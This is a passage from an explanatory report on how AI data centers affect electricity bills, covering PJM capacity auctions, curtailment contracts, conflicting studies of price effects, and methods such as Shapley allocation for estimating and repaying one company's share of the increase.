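A voluntary cut in peak power use can temporarily raise other customers' bills. If the data center used 250 megawatts less at the peak after PJM had bought the capacity, its charge would fall by about $30 million. The total cost of that capacity would stay the same, so other customers would pay the difference until PJM's forecasts reflected the lower demand.

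A binding contract lets the utility plan around the cut. The usual form is interruptible service, in which the customer lets the utility reduce its power at certain times. A customer can also sell its promised cut in the capacity auction. According to Construction Dive, EPRI classifies flexible data centers by how much notice they need, how long and how often they can respond, and how deep and fast the cut is. A data center that can cut its power for two hours with a day's notice is worth less to planners than one that can do it for ten hours with a minute's notice.

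Two of Anthropic's competitors have signed contracts of this kind. In July 2026, Georgia Power (2026) announced a 25-year agreement to supply about 3,200 megawatts to an OpenAI site near Savannah. The utility can reduce delivery by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, and it expects to invest in fewer power plants as a result. The announcement did not specify how many hours a year the utility can reduce delivery. State regulators have since approved the contract, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

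By March 2026, Google had long-term contracts covering 1 gigawatt of cuts in power use at peak demand, according to the company's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). Google limits or shifts machine-learning work when a utility needs to reduce demand, though it acknowledges that only some sites can do this. One of the contracts is with Indiana Michigan Power, which also serves the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses.

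In November, OpenAI said it wanted to extend the Georgia approach to other campuses it develops directly. It will negotiate the size, speed and length of the cuts with each utility, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). Until it agrees on those terms, its plan for the other campuses is only a little firmer than Anthropic's.

### PJM's attempt to require cuts

PJM has tried to require data centers that don't bring new supply to accept power cuts. Its board chose a package in which large customers would either bring their own capacity or accept cuts on request, RTO Insider reported. State legislators from across PJM's region had already proposed letting it cut power to new data centers when demand peaks, and technology companies pushed back, according to the AI Now Institute.

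By July 2026 this had become a plan to register large users and cut their power during shortages, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). It would have applied to new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and PJM would have cut their power before other customers', according to *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* (Tom's Hardware).

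FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves the issue largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). A Senate bill would explicitly let states require data centers to limit their power use at times in return for grid service (Geman).

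FERC is still open to flexible demand in general. In June it told regional grid operators to consider how to serve large customers that can reduce their demand, according to the law firm White & Case. The operators responded on November 16. PJM proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

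One kind of interruptible service did survive in PJM, the "non-firm" service that FERC ordered for data centers located with a power plant. It provides grid power only when lines have room and there is no emergency. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the service carries no charge for generation capacity because PJM doesn't have to plan for that demand. FERC set the terms in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026). A site with its own gas generators could use this service as a backup without making other customers pay for standby power plants.

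### What Anthropic has disclosed

As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have published the size, location or start date of its curtailment systems, or any contract that gives a utility the right to cut the company's power.

Anthropic's one visible step since February came in September, when it joined the AI Energy Management Alliance as one of 18 launch members. Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the group, which lobbies for faster grid connections for data centers that commit to flexible power use. In describing the launch, Sivaram doesn't mention any cuts that members must make. Joining suggests that Anthropic is interested in flexible computing, but membership alone doesn't give PJM a reduction it can subtract from its demand forecast.

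### The cost of idle chips

A company that is short of computing power has a good reason not to cut its electricity use. At the price of Anthropic's Nscale contract, roughly $1,800 per megawatt-hour, the hypothetical data center would leave about $460,000 worth of computing unused for every hour of a 250-megawatt cut. The $30 million saved on its capacity charge would make up for about 65 hours of such cuts a year.

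If customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, the lost revenue may exceed the rental price. The loss could also be lower than the rental price, because a paused training job still finishes later, and limiting a chip's power often reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power use.

Deeper cuts can pay better if the grid operator stops planning for the data center altogether. In the Duke study's 0.25% case, a 1-gigawatt data center would give up about 22 gigawatt-hours a year, worth about $40 million at the Nscale price. Under a non-firm service like PJM's, the data center could avoid the full capacity charge of $119 million.

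Data centers have rarely taken part in programs that pay customers to reduce demand. Norris and colleagues attribute this to contracts that penalize interruptions and to payments too small to make up for lost work. Running a backup diesel generator costs about $280 per megawatt-hour in fuel, much less than idling the chips. Reducing a data center's demand on the grid could therefore lower bills across the region but expose people living next to the site to more exhaust.

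A faster connection is a much bigger reward than a lower capacity charge. At the Nscale price, a month of the hypothetical data center's computing is worth about $1.3 billion, before subtracting the cost of the chips. Cutting power use by 25% for 100 hours a year would idle about $0.9 billion of computing over twenty years. A developer should be willing to promise a lot of flexibility to connect a few months sooner.

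Once the data center is running, that reward is gone, and its operator only loses by cutting power use. *For data centers, demand flexibility is a responsibility* (Madaeni, 2026) argues that grid operators and ratepayers will trust flexibility when it becomes a firm commitment. The contract also has to last, because if a data center accepts cuts only until the utility finishes its upgrades and then switches to full service, the region will need the extra 250 megawatts after all.

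At leased sites, the landlord may sign the utility contract while Anthropic controls the computing jobs that have to slow down. The lease would then have to require Anthropic to reduce power use when the utility asks, and state which company receives the savings.

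## What studies find about data centers and electricity bills

Anthropic promised to cover the price increases its data centers cause, but researchers disagree about how often data centers raise household bills. The market monitor for PJM's region attributes $29.4 billion of capacity costs to data centers. Economists at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average prices, after inflation, fell in the states where electricity use grew most. Both results are reasonably sound, and they differ because they cover different years and different parts of the bill.

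### Household prices and their other causes

The average US electricity price rose 23% from 2019 to 2024, roughly in line with inflation, according to the Berkeley laboratory's paper, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, however, the average residential price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review that Google's charitable arm supported. *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that prices kept climbing in early 2026, especially in PJM's region and the Southeast.

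Electricity price changes have varied widely by state. Between 2019 and 2025, the residential price rose by 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, 9 cents in Maine and 8 cents in Massachusetts. After inflation, the average price across all customers fell in 23 states. The Columbia review projects that data center growth will stay concentrated in places such as northern Virginia, Texas and Ohio, so data centers are unlikely to be the main reason for the largest increases.

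In California, the main reason rates have risen is wildfire costs, which made up 17% of the big utilities' revenue requirements by June 2024, up from 1.7% in 2019. That is equivalent to about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Storms have also raised rates elsewhere. After the 2024 hurricanes, Florida regulators approved increases of 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at three utilities for 12 to 18 months. Recovery from Maine's 2024 winter storms costs the average Central Maine Power customer about $20 a month. In Texas, storm repairs accounted for 45% of a 4.7% rate increase that the utility Oncor proposed in 2025, according to Bates White's *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026).

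The grid is also old. About 70% of the country's power transformers have been in service for at least 25 years. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that annual investment in local distribution networks rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. Utilities spent most of that on replacing and strengthening equipment rather than extending service to new areas.

Electricity prices also depend on fuel prices, which can change quickly. Wiser and colleagues estimate that electricity prices rose by about 0.9 cents between 2021 and 2023 in the ten states most exposed to natural gas prices, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas more expensive. Gas prices then fell, but Bates White expects growing exports of liquefied gas to raise them again. Rhodium Group lists exports and armed conflict, along with data centers, among the reasons that the long period of cheap electricity ended after 2021.

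More increases are coming. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Regulators granted 66% of what utilities requested in 2025, the Center on Global Energy Policy reports, and much of the cost hasn't reached bills yet. Some of this money will pay for equipment that serves data centers, but data centers won't necessarily be the reason a household's bill goes up in 2027.

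### PJM's auctions with and without data centers

The most direct evidence of an increase comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. For each capacity auction, it removes existing and forecast data centers from the demand forecast, calculates the price and total cost that would have resulted, and subtracts that total from the actual total.

Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, said in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total, for the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, it was $29.4 billion, or 46%. The table combines the monitor's figures with the prices in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

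| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Amount attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Outside the monitor's total |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $16.6 billion for 2025 and 2026 together |
| 2026 | $329.17 (capped) | $16.1 billion | Included in the line above |
| 2027 | $333.44 (capped) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (capped) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

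The data centers' share fell from about 54% in the first two auctions to 38% in the latest one, although PJM was forecasting more of them. The price cap explains at least part of this, because the monitor's calculation shows no extra cost from added demand once the price reaches the cap. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) simulates the latest auction without the cap and finds a total cost of $29.7 billion. Without data centers, the auction would have cost about $10.1 billion. If that figure stayed the same with no cap, data centers would have added almost $20 billion.

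Buying enough capacity to meet PJM's full reserve target would have added about $0.8 billion to the cost of the capped auction, according to Power Magazine. PJM agreed to the cap for only four auctions, and July's was the third.

The monitor's numbers cover more than what households lost. They include the capacity charges that data centers themselves pay, about $119 million a year per gigawatt at the latest price. If the forecast contained, for illustration, 20 gigawatts of data centers, they would pay about $2.4 billion of the $6.3 billion. Factories, offices and shops pay part of the rest, and buyers with their own plants or fixed contracts avoid some of it.

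Most of the effect comes from unbuilt data centers. Of the $6.5 billion in the auction for 2027, about $6.2 billion related to projects that could open by the start of the delivery year, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. If those projects open late or never open, existing customers will pay for the capacity bought for them. State consumer advocates and the monitor therefore asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

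The monitor's calculation also removes data centers from an auction without changing which power plants exist. If prices had stayed low, some old plants might have closed, and the price without data centers would then have been higher than the monitor calculates. This objection is stronger the longer data centers are assumed to have been absent, so it is weak for the first auction, when the price rose ninefold in one step, and stronger for the fourth.

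#### Did PJM's rules cause the increase?

Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers for higher electricity bills. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros spent six months rebuilding the computer model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in the model cost the region's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. They also argue that the auction's design magnifies such errors. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the US grid, so it has something to gain from finding fault with PJM's.

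The two explanations are compatible. PJM's model and rules determine how much capacity it must buy and how steeply the price climbs when supply is short, and data centers add to the shortage. Changing either the rules and model or the data center demand might have prevented much of the increase, so the $12 billion and the monitor's figures overlap and can't meaningfully be added together or subtracted from each other.

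Capacity is also only one part of wholesale cost. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's total wholesale costs for the year to date had risen 46% to $56.7 billion when the monitor reported in August 2026, and that data center load made up 9% of that total. That share is far below 38%, but it is a share of all wholesale costs, including energy, while the 38% applies only to capacity that customers won't start paying for until 2028.

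Bowring says data centers have also raised the energy and transmission costs that customers pay. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from such increases, but Bowring thinks PJM's current rules make that impossible. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else.

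### Wholesale prices near data centers

*AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (Bloomberg, September 2025) found that wholesale electricity in some areas near data centers cost up to 267% more than five years earlier. Bloomberg combined prices at individual points on the grid, known as nodes, with a database of data center locations. According to notes in MUFG's *AI Data Centers Driving Resurgent Demand for Natural Gas* (2025), Bloomberg decided which nodes had significant data center activity nearby using a variable threshold based on the total data center capacity around each node.

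The 267% increase is the top of the range, not a typical figure, and it looks larger because it is measured from 2020. The pandemic had reduced demand that year and gas was cheap, so prices at many nodes would have risen without any data centers. Developers also prefer sites near cities, fiber-optic cables and large substations, where other customers may already have been congesting the lines and raising prices.

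Comparing near and distant nodes would also miss much of the effect, because a data center can change the energy price at nodes hundreds of miles away. Only the part of the price that reflects crowded transmission lines is local. A stronger test would track prices at the same nodes before and after a data center opened and compare them with prices at similar nodes that faced the same gas prices and weather.

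Percentage increases in wholesale prices also sound alarming when readers apply them to a whole bill. Suppose the price at one node rose from 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to 7.3 cents, an increase of about 267%. If the supplier passed on the full increase, a household paying 15 cents in total would then pay 20.3 cents, which is a painful increase of about 36% but far less than 267%.

### Forecasts for 2030

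The consulting firm ICF (2025) expects US electricity demand to be 25% higher in 2030 than in 2023 and projects that residential rates will rise 15% to 40% by 2030. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *With US Electricity Demand Set to Skyrocket, the Call for Solutions Accelerates* (2025) explains that ICF modeled the price per kilowatt-hour at only four utilities, starting from 2025 rates. For DTE Energy customers in Michigan, for example, that price might rise from just over 20 cents to nearly 30. News coverage often presents these rate projections as a forecast of higher bills across the country.

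ICF's projection covers the total change in rates, including the effect of utilities' spending on storms, old equipment and fuel, so it doesn't show how much data centers will add. Five years of 2.5% inflation would raise prices by 13%, so if ICF's figures include inflation, the low end is barely an increase after inflation.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, isolate the effect of data centers, though only in Texas. They modeled how 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, would affect wholesale prices and the construction of power plants and transmission lines, and how the costs would reach households. In one representative case, residential costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $172 a year for a home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours.

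Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. Texas has no capacity market, so this is evidence that the effect on market prices doesn't depend on PJM's unusual capacity auction. The split also suggests that a company could pay for every grid upgrade it needs, as Anthropic has promised, and still leave most of the increase in place.

When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the price increase fell to 0.92 cents, or $97 a year for the same home. When they excluded data centers from the customers who share transmission costs, it rose to 1.87 cents, or $196 a year. New supply near the data centers therefore helps households much more than the data centers' contributions to transmission costs, which also help.

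The model assumes that developers build everything they have announced, which they rarely do. If they build half, the increase might be much less than half of what the model projects, because meeting a smaller shortage would take fewer expensive plants. Demand that grows faster than new supply would make the increase larger.

### How growth can lower the average price

A new data center can spread the fixed costs of a utility's existing power plants over more sales, just as it can with the transmission network. The average price falls if the new customer costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the existing average:

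*added cost ÷ added sales < existing cost ÷ existing sales*

Suppose the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center connects to a utility that owns its power plants and sells 30 terawatt-hours a year at a cost of $3.6 billion, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has spare plants and can supply the data center's 7 terawatt-hours for 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its average cost falls to 11.2 cents. If it has to build expensive new plants and supplying the data center costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average rises to 12.6 cents. A home that used 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year and paid the average cost would pay about $79 less a year in the first case and about $60 more in the second.

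Wiser and colleagues tested whether growth in electricity use had raised or lowered prices in the 48 contiguous states. They compared each state's change in average inflation-adjusted price from 2019 to 2024 with eight factors, including growth in electricity use, exposure to gas prices, renewable energy mandates and the state's earlier price trend. On average, a 10% increase in electricity use was associated with a price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The model's estimates were within half a cent of the actual change in 38 states, which is good for such a simple model. The link between growth and lower prices was among its most stable results.

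Their explanation is that most of the recent rise in costs came from transmission and distribution, and that utilities often spent the money replacing existing equipment instead of serving new customers. When sales grew, more customers shared costs that utilities would have incurred anyway. The Center on Global Energy Policy adds that wind and solar power served new demand at less than the average cost of the existing system.

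Cause and effect could also run the other way, because companies build data centers where power is cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) points out that states that kept their average prices relatively low added more data center capacity than states with large increases. Wiser and colleagues argue that customers adjust their electricity use only slightly when prices change, so reverse causation shouldn't distort a five-year comparison much. That is convincing for households, which don't move to another state for cheaper power, but less so for companies choosing where to build data centers.

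The study also counted all growth in electricity use, from factories and electric cars as well as data centers. Its sample of 48 states is small for an analysis of eight factors.

### Do households get the saving?

A utility's average price can fall without lowering the price households pay. In the example above, suppose the data center costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to serve and pays exactly 8 cents. The utility's average price falls from 12 cents to 11.2 because it now sells a lot of cheap power to one customer, but households save nothing.

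The most important qualification to the Berkeley study is that the link between demand growth and lower prices was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Wiser and colleagues looked only at residential prices. Commercial customers led the growth in those years, and Wiser and colleagues note that cost allocation has tended to favor large customers, which may help explain the difference. The study is good evidence that growth didn't generally push up household prices before 2025, but weak evidence that it lowered them.

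Even when a data center pays more than it costs to serve, households have to wait for regulators to lower their rates. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill*, accuses some utilities of combining up-to-date costs with old, lower sales figures to "lock in" higher rates. If the utility in the example divided its new cost of $4.16 billion by its old sales of 30 terawatt-hours, it would set an average rate of 13.9 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 11.2. With the data center running, it would collect about $970 million a year more than its costs.

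Few regulators would accept a mismatch that obvious, and a data center usually has its own rate. But smaller mismatches are plausible, because rate cases often rely on a past year's sales and a data center can double its electricity use in months. The AES Indiana case, which regulators reopened after the utility's agreements with Google, raised the same problem. Burgess, of the consulting firm Current Energy Group, thinks utilities whose revenue is growing quickly should bear more of the early cost and risk.

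*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a sponsored study by the consulting firm E3, reviewed earlier quantitative analyses and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers under existing rates. Some of those analyses found that data centers paid more than it cost to serve them, which could lower everyone else's rates. E3 says regulators will have to keep updating how they divide costs to prevent such a subsidy as demand grows.

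That conclusion is limited by the data available to the researchers. Martin and Peskoe explain that utilities ask regulators to keep their contracts with data centers confidential, which makes it hard to tell whether other customers are subsidizing the data centers. Regulators also face political pressure to approve the projects, and technology companies have repeatedly told them that they could invest in another state if the rates are unfavorable.

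E3's finding and the market monitor's can both be true. A data center that pays all the costs regulators assign to it receives no subsidy, but it can still raise the auction price.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies disagree less than their headlines, because each one measures a different price:

| Study | What it measures | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM market monitor | Capacity costs with and without data centers | June 2025 to May 2029 | $29.4 billion more | Includes unbuilt data centers and data centers' own charges |
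| Bloomberg | Wholesale prices near data centers | 2020 to 2025 | Up to 267% higher | Doesn't separate data centers from other causes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Modeled household costs in Texas | Announced projects to 2030 | 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour more | Assumes developers build every project |
| ICF | Residential rates at four utilities | 2025 to 2030 | 15% to 40% higher | Includes every cause of higher rates |
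| Wiser and colleagues | Average prices in 48 states | 2019 to 2024 | 0.6 cents lower per 10% growth | Effect on households unclear |

Timing accounts for much of the gap. The Berkeley study ends in 2024, before the first of PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. It also covers a period when demand grew slowly overall and many regions still had spare power plants. Wiser and colleagues treat PJM's capacity auctions as proof that a jump in demand can raise retail prices significantly in the near term, and they don't assume the earlier pattern will continue.

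A data center can also lower bills near its site while raising them slightly across a much larger area. In the earlier transmission example, the hypothetical data center joined a utility zone with 10 gigawatts of peak demand and saved existing customers there $59 million a year. If it also raised PJM's capacity price by $5 per megawatt-day, as assumed above, customers in the zone would pay about $18 million more for capacity and still be $41 million better off. Buyers in the rest of PJM's region would pay about $232 million more and get none of the transmission saving.

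A study of that utility would find that the data center lowered bills, and a study of PJM would find that it raised them. A comparison of state averages will also miss the effect if every state in the region faces the same capacity price, because the states without data centers pay the increase too.

### When growth raises bills and when it lowers them

Growth in electricity demand is most likely to lower household bills where a utility has spare plants and lines, owns most of its generation, and charges the new customer more than the cost of serving it. Regulators then have to pass the surplus on to households. These conditions were fairly common in the years the Berkeley study covers. They are harder to meet with a gigawatt-scale data center, which can use up a utility's spare capacity by itself.

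Bills are most likely to rise where supply is already short and households buy at market prices. PJM meets both conditions for many of its customers. Texas may also meet them if a large part of the 38.9 gigawatts arrives before new plants do. Bills rise more if the grid needs expensive upgrades and the rules spread the cost over all customers.

A utility that owns its power plants protects its customers from market prices only for a while. Once its spare plants are in use, it has to build or buy more supply, and it adds the cost to its rates in the next rate case. If new plants cost more per kilowatt-hour than the old ones, customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

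Price increases can also be temporary. High prices encourage developers to build plants, and if those plants are cheap enough, the larger system could eventually cost less per kilowatt-hour than the old one. But the latest PJM auction attracted few new plants, even at more than 11 times the 2024 price. The New Jersey investigation found that uncertainty about data center demand and PJM's own rules discouraged investors. Until developers build more plants, each new data center in the region adds demand for roughly the same supply.

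## Estimating and repaying one company's effect on prices

A regional study can find that data centers raised prices without showing how much any one company owes. Anthropic has promised to work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of its own demand, but it has not named a method. The experts would have to estimate how much Anthropic's data centers raise prices, then multiply that increase by the electricity and capacity that everyone else buys. The hard part is choosing what to compare prices against and which buyers to count, and some of those choices can change the amount owed from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to zero.

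### Prices with and without the data center

Electricity prices also change for reasons unrelated to a new data center, so comparing prices before and after it opens would misstate its effect. PJM's average energy price rose by $16.99 per megawatt-hour in 2025, or about 50%, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Fuel and other consumables accounted for 58.5% of the increase, so a company that opened a data center that year and covered the whole increase would have paid mostly for more expensive gas.

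The experts therefore need a counterfactual, an estimate of what prices would have been without the data center. They could produce one in four steps:

1. Run a computer model of the market with the data center in it, using the year's actual fuel prices, weather and demand, and check that the modeled prices are close to the real ones.
2. Remove the data center's demand, hour by hour. Also remove any power plant that exists only because of the data center, and any power cuts that its operator made under contract.
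3. Run the model again and leave everything else the same.
4. Subtract the second set of prices from the first.

The second step credits Anthropic for what it has done to limit the price increase. In the earlier examples, 3.2 gigawatts of new solar counted for 0.32 gigawatts at the peak, and a 25% cut in power use counted for 0.25 gigawatts. If the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center had both, only 0.43 gigawatts of its peak demand would push up the capacity price.

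That credit should depend on whether the cuts are reliable. PJM's market monitor modeled what would happen if some new AI demand failed to drop when required. A 10% failure rate raised capacity costs from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion, according to Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a ‘regulatory fiction’?*.

Analysts already make estimates of this kind. The monitor reruns PJM's capacity auctions without data centers, and when it published an earlier set of reruns in September 2024, PJM (2024) did not dispute the results. A data center raises prices by adding demand, and energy-efficiency programs have used the same logic in reverse for years. When customers use less electricity, the market price falls for everybody, an effect analysts call DRIPE (demand reduction induced price effects). SEE Action (2015), an energy-efficiency network of state and local officials,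 reported that several states, especially in the Northeast, had begun to count DRIPE as a real and quantifiable benefit.

Taylor, Hedman and colleagues (2016) note that the theory of DRIPE is simple but that measuring the effect has proved far more complicated. Even a good market model may be too coarse to measure the effect of a single site. The Texas model that Zhou and colleagues used produced an average price of $37.50 per megawatt-hour for the summer of 2021, very close to the real average of $37. But a single data center might change the price by only 10 cents, a fifth of that 50-cent error. Much of the error cancels out when the same model estimates prices both with and without the data center. The model was much worse at matching prices on particular days, so an annual total is more credible than a daily one.

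#### What else would have been different?

The third step assumes that nothing else would change without the data center, which is rarely true for long. Power plant owners might have made different offers in that market. PJM gives the same caveat about its simulation of the July 2026 auction without a price cap, which reused the offers suppliers had made under the cap. Over several years, lower prices might also have led owners to close some old plants, a caveat that applies to the monitor's estimates too. Those closures would have pushed prices back up, so Anthropic would owe less.

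How quickly investors respond is uncertain. *AI for AI* (2026) models a market in which each new plant lowers the price its owner earns on all its other plants, so investors eventually build more slowly even though data centers keep arriving. If real investors behave that way, the price effect could last much longer than it would if supply simply caught up with demand.

A reasonable compromise would be to hold the set of power plants fixed for the first few years, when nobody could have built much in response to the data centers, and then let the model add and close plants. The experts should choose the date of the switch before they see the results, because the choice could save or cost Anthropic a lot of money.

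### Calculating the amount owed

Once the experts have the two price differences, the amount owed for a year is:

*amount owed = (change in energy price × others' energy use) + (change in capacity price × others' capacity obligation × days)*

"Others" means every buyer except the data center, which has already paid the higher prices on its own bill. Assume that the hypothetical data center raises the energy price by $0.10 per megawatt-hour and the capacity price by $3 per megawatt-day. Other customers buy 500 terawatt-hours of energy, which is 500 million megawatt-hours, and need 100,000 megawatts of capacity:

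*$0.10 × 500,000,000 = $50 million*

*$3 × 100,000 × 365 = about $110 million*

Anthropic would owe about $160 million a year. This estimate uses smaller quantities than PJM's actual totals to account for buyers whose own plants or fixed contracts protect them from market prices. The actual totals were about 811 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), and 138,318 megawatts of capacity in the latest auction.

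A home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year and 2.5 kilowatts at the peak would pay only about $3.80 more a year. But as Taylor and colleagues point out about DRIPE, small changes in rates add up to very large sums when they apply to every customer in a market.

The formula uses one average change in the energy price, but prices rise most in the hours when households use the most power. In Zhou and colleagues' model, data centers raised the wholesale price by 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour for a customer with constant demand. Weighted by when existing customers use electricity, it was 1.53 cents. A simple average would have missed about a quarter of the cost. To avoid this, the experts could calculate the energy part for each hour and add up the results.

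#### How sensitive the sum is

The quantities in the formula are fairly easy to look up, so most of the uncertainty is in the two price changes. The table uses the same 500 terawatt-hours and 100,000 megawatts throughout and varies only how much prices respond to the hypothetical data center.

| Market conditions | Energy price rise per MWh | Capacity price rise per MW-day | Amount owed per year |
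|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of spare supply | $0.02 | $0.50 | $28 million |
| The example above | $0.10 | $3 | $160 million |
| Tight supply | $0.50 | $15 | $798 million |
| Tight supply, capacity price at its cap | $0.50 | $0 | $250 million |

Recent evidence suggests that the price increase in the example is low for a tight market. In a model of Texas by Zhou and colleagues, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers at any one of six places raised the average wholesale price by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, even with new plants and lines to serve them. That is more than 80 cents per gigawatt, over eight times the 10 cents in the example. But the model covers only May to October, when demand in Texas is high.

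The capacity price can respond even more sharply, because PJM's auction uses a demand curve that raises the price as supply gets scarce. Monitoring Analytics (2025) described one version in which the price would fall by half as supply rose from 99% to 101.5% of the requirement. In PJM's latest auction, that range would span about 3,600 megawatts. With a top price of $325 per megawatt-day and no change in suppliers' offers, each gigawatt of demand within that range could raise the price by about $45 per megawatt-day, 15 times the figure in the example.

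The monitor's results can serve as a check. Dividing its estimate of the added capacity cost by the data center demand in each forecast gives an average cost per gigawatt. The last column shows the cost after subtracting roughly what the data centers would pay for their own capacity.

| Year beginning in June | Data centers in the forecast | Added capacity cost | Cost per gigawatt | Cost to others per gigawatt |
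|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion | $1.18 billion | About $1.08 billion |
| 2026 | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion | $606 million | About $490 million |
| 2027 | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion | $381 million | About $260 million |

Much of the decline is due to the price cap. Even the lowest figure in the last column is more than twice the $110 million capacity charge in the example. But these figures are averages over all data centers, and one company's effect can be much larger or smaller.

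### When several data centers arrive together

Data centers' effects on prices don't simply add up. The first data center in a region may use spare power plants that are cheap to run, while the next one requires expensive ones. If one data center alone would raise the price by 1 unit and two identical ones raise it by 4, consumers pay the 4-unit increase, and the two owners have to divide the cost of repaying it.

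| Rule | Each owner pays for | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Charge each as if it came first | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Charge each as if it came last | 3 units | 6 units |
| Average over both orders | 2 units | 4 units |

*As if first* compares the market with one data center to the same market with none. The advantage is that no company pays more because a competitor chose the same region. But consumers still pay half of the increase, which neither company would count as its own.

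*As if last* removes only one company's data center from the actual market. The price effect falls from 4 units to 1, so that company caused 3. This is the most literal reading of Anthropic's promise, because it measures what consumers would save if Anthropic alone had not built its data center. If only Anthropic pays, consumers end up exactly where they would have been without that data center. The rule fails when every company makes the same promise, since together they would pay for 6 units of harm when only 4 occurred.

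*Averaging over both orders* gives the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A data center adds 1 unit if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so each owner pays for the average, 2. The payments always add up to the full effect, and the owners of two identical data centers always pay the same amount. These are strong advantages if several companies are going to repay consumers, as their pledges suggest.

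An exact calculation requires a price estimate for every possible combination of companies, which means 1,024 model runs for ten companies and more than a million for 20. Analysts can approximate the result with a random sample of the possible orders, but they would still need detailed information about every competitor's sites, which Anthropic doesn't have.

Two simpler methods also recover the full 4 units. Regulators could charge data centers in their actual order of arrival, so that the first pays for 1 unit and the second for 3. That would encourage companies to claim an early place in the queue, and people would argue over whether a site "arrives" when its owner signs a contract, when it enters a forecast or when it opens. Regulators could instead split the total in proportion to each data center's demand at the peak, in megawatts. With identical data centers, this gives the same answer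 as the Shapley value and needs only two model runs, one with all the data centers and one with none. This method is less fair to a data center in an uncongested area, which would pay the same per megawatt as one behind a congested transmission line.

#### A real market can reverse the pattern

The example makes "as if first" look like the cheap rule for companies and "as if last" like the expensive one, but this isn't always so. Zhou and colleagues tested what happened when developers built only part of the 38.9 gigawatts they had announced in Texas:

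| Share of announced data centers built | Increase in wholesale price, cents per kWh | Added by the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1.12 | 0.36 |

If four companies each owned a quarter, charging each as if it had come first would recover a total of 2.68 cents for an increase of 1.12 cents, and charging each as if it had come last would recover 1.44 cents. An equal split would charge each company 0.28 cents.

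The first quarter of the demand matters so much because it raises the price enough to pay for new power plants. After that, the model can add more plants at about the same cost. The jump at the end comes partly from how the calculation treats prices above the Texas limit of $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Before Zhou and colleagues capped prices at that limit, the increase was 2.4 to 2.7 cents regardless of how much of the demand arrived. On those figures, charging each company as if it came last would recover almost nothing. Neither extreme rule reliably protects consumers in every market, which is a good reason to use the average or simply divide by megawatts.

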